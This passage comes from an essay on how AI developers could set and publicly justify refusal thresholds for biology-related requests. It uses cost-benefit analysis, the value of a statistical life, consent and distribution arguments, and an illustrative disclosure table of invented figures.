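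Ackerman and Heinzerling also think the numbers leave out much of what people care about. About 3,000 people died in the attacks of 11 September 2001, far fewer than the 43,500 who die on American roads in a year, and they approve of a national response that wasn't based on the number of deaths. People have reasons for fearing dangers that are involuntary, man-made or beyond their control, and an engineered epidemic is all three.

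Righetti's result also illustrates the related problem of false precision. His dollar total exceeds the threshold for severe harm by only 5%, but the credible interval for the death toll behind it spans a factor of about 250, so we can learn almost nothing from the comparison about which side of the threshold the risk is on. He also notes that experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism, so sharing a model doesn't ensure agreement.

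Defenders of calculation can reply that a verbal judgment would be just as imprecise and harder to criticise. If a company announces that a risk is "acceptable", nobody can find the equivalent of the 5%. That seems right, but it shows only that the inputs should be public, not that a single dollar total should decide the matter. The total is what busy people will remember from a report of more than 120 pages.

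Sunstein doesn't insist that the total settle the decision either. He says it could bind the regulator, create a presumption that special circumstances can overturn, or be one consideration among several. He also concedes to his opponents that what people will pay depends on what they can afford, that people may want different things as citizens than as consumers, and that regulators might do well to guard against the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities. These concessions apply to epidemics started with AI's help.

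### Consent

Sunstein (2013), in *The value of a statistical life*, explains when willingness to pay is a good guide. Suppose everyone in a town would pay at most $60 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk from the drinking water, and a new rule would remove it by adding $100 to each person's water bill. The rule would make all of them, including the poor, worse off by their own judgment. Sunstein calls cases like this Easy Cases because the people protected pay the whole cost.

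Cases are harder when some people benefit from a rule and others bear its costs. The beneficiaries may gain more in wellbeing than the others lose, even if the costs in dollars exceed the benefits. A biology filter is a hard case because it protects everyone, but its costs fall on researchers, companies and future patients. Sunstein advises following the calculation in hard cases unless there is a compelling reason to depart from it. This is practical for a regulator, but someone still has to decide which reasons are compelling.

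People often ask for more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one. In one of Sunstein's examples, they would pay $25 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk but want $100 to take it on, which implies a VSL of $2.5 million in the first case and $10 million in the second. Sunstein reports that the difference disappears in wage studies, because one worker gains the same $600 by taking a risk that another gives up by avoiding it.

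People can't turn down an epidemic the way they can turn down a risky job. If the public has a right not to face a new risk, a developer should ask how much people would need to be paid to accept it. If the developer has a right to release the model, the question is how much people would pay to stop it. Using a standard value of a statistical life (VSL) skips the question of who holds the right, and few readers would notice, because the number looks the same either way.

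### Distribution and small benefits

With a loose filter, people in rich countries would usually get new medicines first, while people in poor countries would share the added danger almost from the start. Adding the benefits and harms into a single total assumes that a gain to one group can offset a loss to another.

The calculation also assumes that enough small gains can outweigh a death. In the earlier invented example, a refused request cost the average user $58 worth of work. At $8.75 million per death, about 151,000 refusals count as much as one death. Someone could reasonably object that no number of minor delays justifies letting a person die.

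The usual reply, that people make this trade for themselves all the time, works only when the users and the people at risk are the same. At that price, each of the 151,000 users would accept a 1-in-151,000 chance of dying in return for $58, and many people take risks of that size on the road for less. If the users alone bore the risk, the trade would give each of them what they would have chosen. But a student in Boston can get the $58 while a farmer in Malawi bears part of the risk.

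The objection about small benefits is weaker for serious research, because refusals that delay a vaccine can also lead to deaths. So it would help to separate refusals that only waste people's time from those that could lead to deaths. The objection applies only to the first group.

### Who may choose the inputs

For more than four decades, American presidents have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations. In 2003 the White House budget office issued guidelines, known as Circular A-4, to standardise these analyses. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. People who object to the final rule can often challenge it in court.

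This process lets the public reject an input that specialists prefer, whether or not the public is right. The EPA's science advisers recommended valuing risks differently depending on the kind of person and danger, because willingness to pay differs. They regarded the criticism of age-based values as a failure of communication. American agencies have nonetheless generally kept one value for everyone.

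Published procedures don't guarantee good choices, and critics thought the EPA made a bad one when it stopped putting a dollar value on some of the lives its air pollution rules save. But outsiders could see that change and object to it. An AI company could make an equivalent change to its calculation without outsiders knowing. Its board may review the decision but doesn't represent the people who would catch the virus.

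There are reasons to let companies decide anyway. They know their models best and can change a filter in days, while a federal rule can take years. No government has produced the inputs to the calculation for them, and they can't avoid deciding, because a model either answers a question or doesn't. The main argument against is that a company bears part of the cost of refusing, through lost customers, but almost none of the cost of an epidemic, so it has a reason to prefer low probabilities, a low dollar value per death and median estimates.

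A company could reduce this conflict by letting others choose some of the inputs. Under an institutional version of Jeffrey's division of labour, an outside body would pick the forecasters, and a public authority would set the price of a death, the treatment of future people and the degree of caution. The company would supply what only it knows, such as how many requests it refuses. American rules would be an awkward source for the public authority's values, since most of the people at risk live elsewhere and never had a chance to comment on those rules.

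### What outsiders would need to see

For Rudner, objectivity meant that scientists should be precise about the value judgments they had made, rather than hide or eliminate them. A refusal threshold could meet that standard if the developer published something like the following, whose entries are all invented.

| What to disclose | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The event | Any epidemic that people start, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 10,000 |
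| The comparison | This model with and without the filter, while other companies' current models stay available |
| The reduction in risk | Median 0.005 percentage points a year, mean 0.013, 90% interval 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| The average death toll | 2.5 million, from records of natural epidemics |
| Where the inputs came from | Laboratory success from a trial, the rate of attempts from nine experts' judgment |
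| Who the experts were | Nine people whom a university chose, two of them former employees, with each person's answers |
| Research lost | 400,000 legitimate requests at $3,500 each, or $1.4 billion a year, with 50 sample refusals |
| Price of a death | $8.75 million, with results at $1.3 million and $14.1 million |
| Rule | Refuse if the mean harm prevented is worth more than the research lost |
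| What is missing | Reasoning about particular viruses, which a government laboratory has checked |

From these entries, an outsider could work out that the filter prevents about 325 expected deaths a year, a benefit of $2.8 billion against $1.4 billion of lost research. Someone who prefers the median would get 125 deaths and a benefit of $1.1 billion, and could argue for a looser filter. So could someone who values preventing a death at $1.3 million, which would reduce the benefit to $0.4 billion. A critic who distrusts the two former employees could leave out their answers and see whether the result changes. A vaccine researcher who finds her own work among the sample refusals could challenge the $3,500 figure.

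The list of omissions is important because companies can have good security reasons for secrecy but can also use security as an excuse. If a company names an independent reader of the withheld part, outsiders have some assurance that it contains what the company claims.

Besides publishing the table, a developer would have to let people object, answer the serious objections in writing and record what it changed, as an agency does with public comments. It would need to do this before changing the threshold, while objections could still affect the choice. In an emergency, it could change the filter first and explain the change within a fixed number of days.
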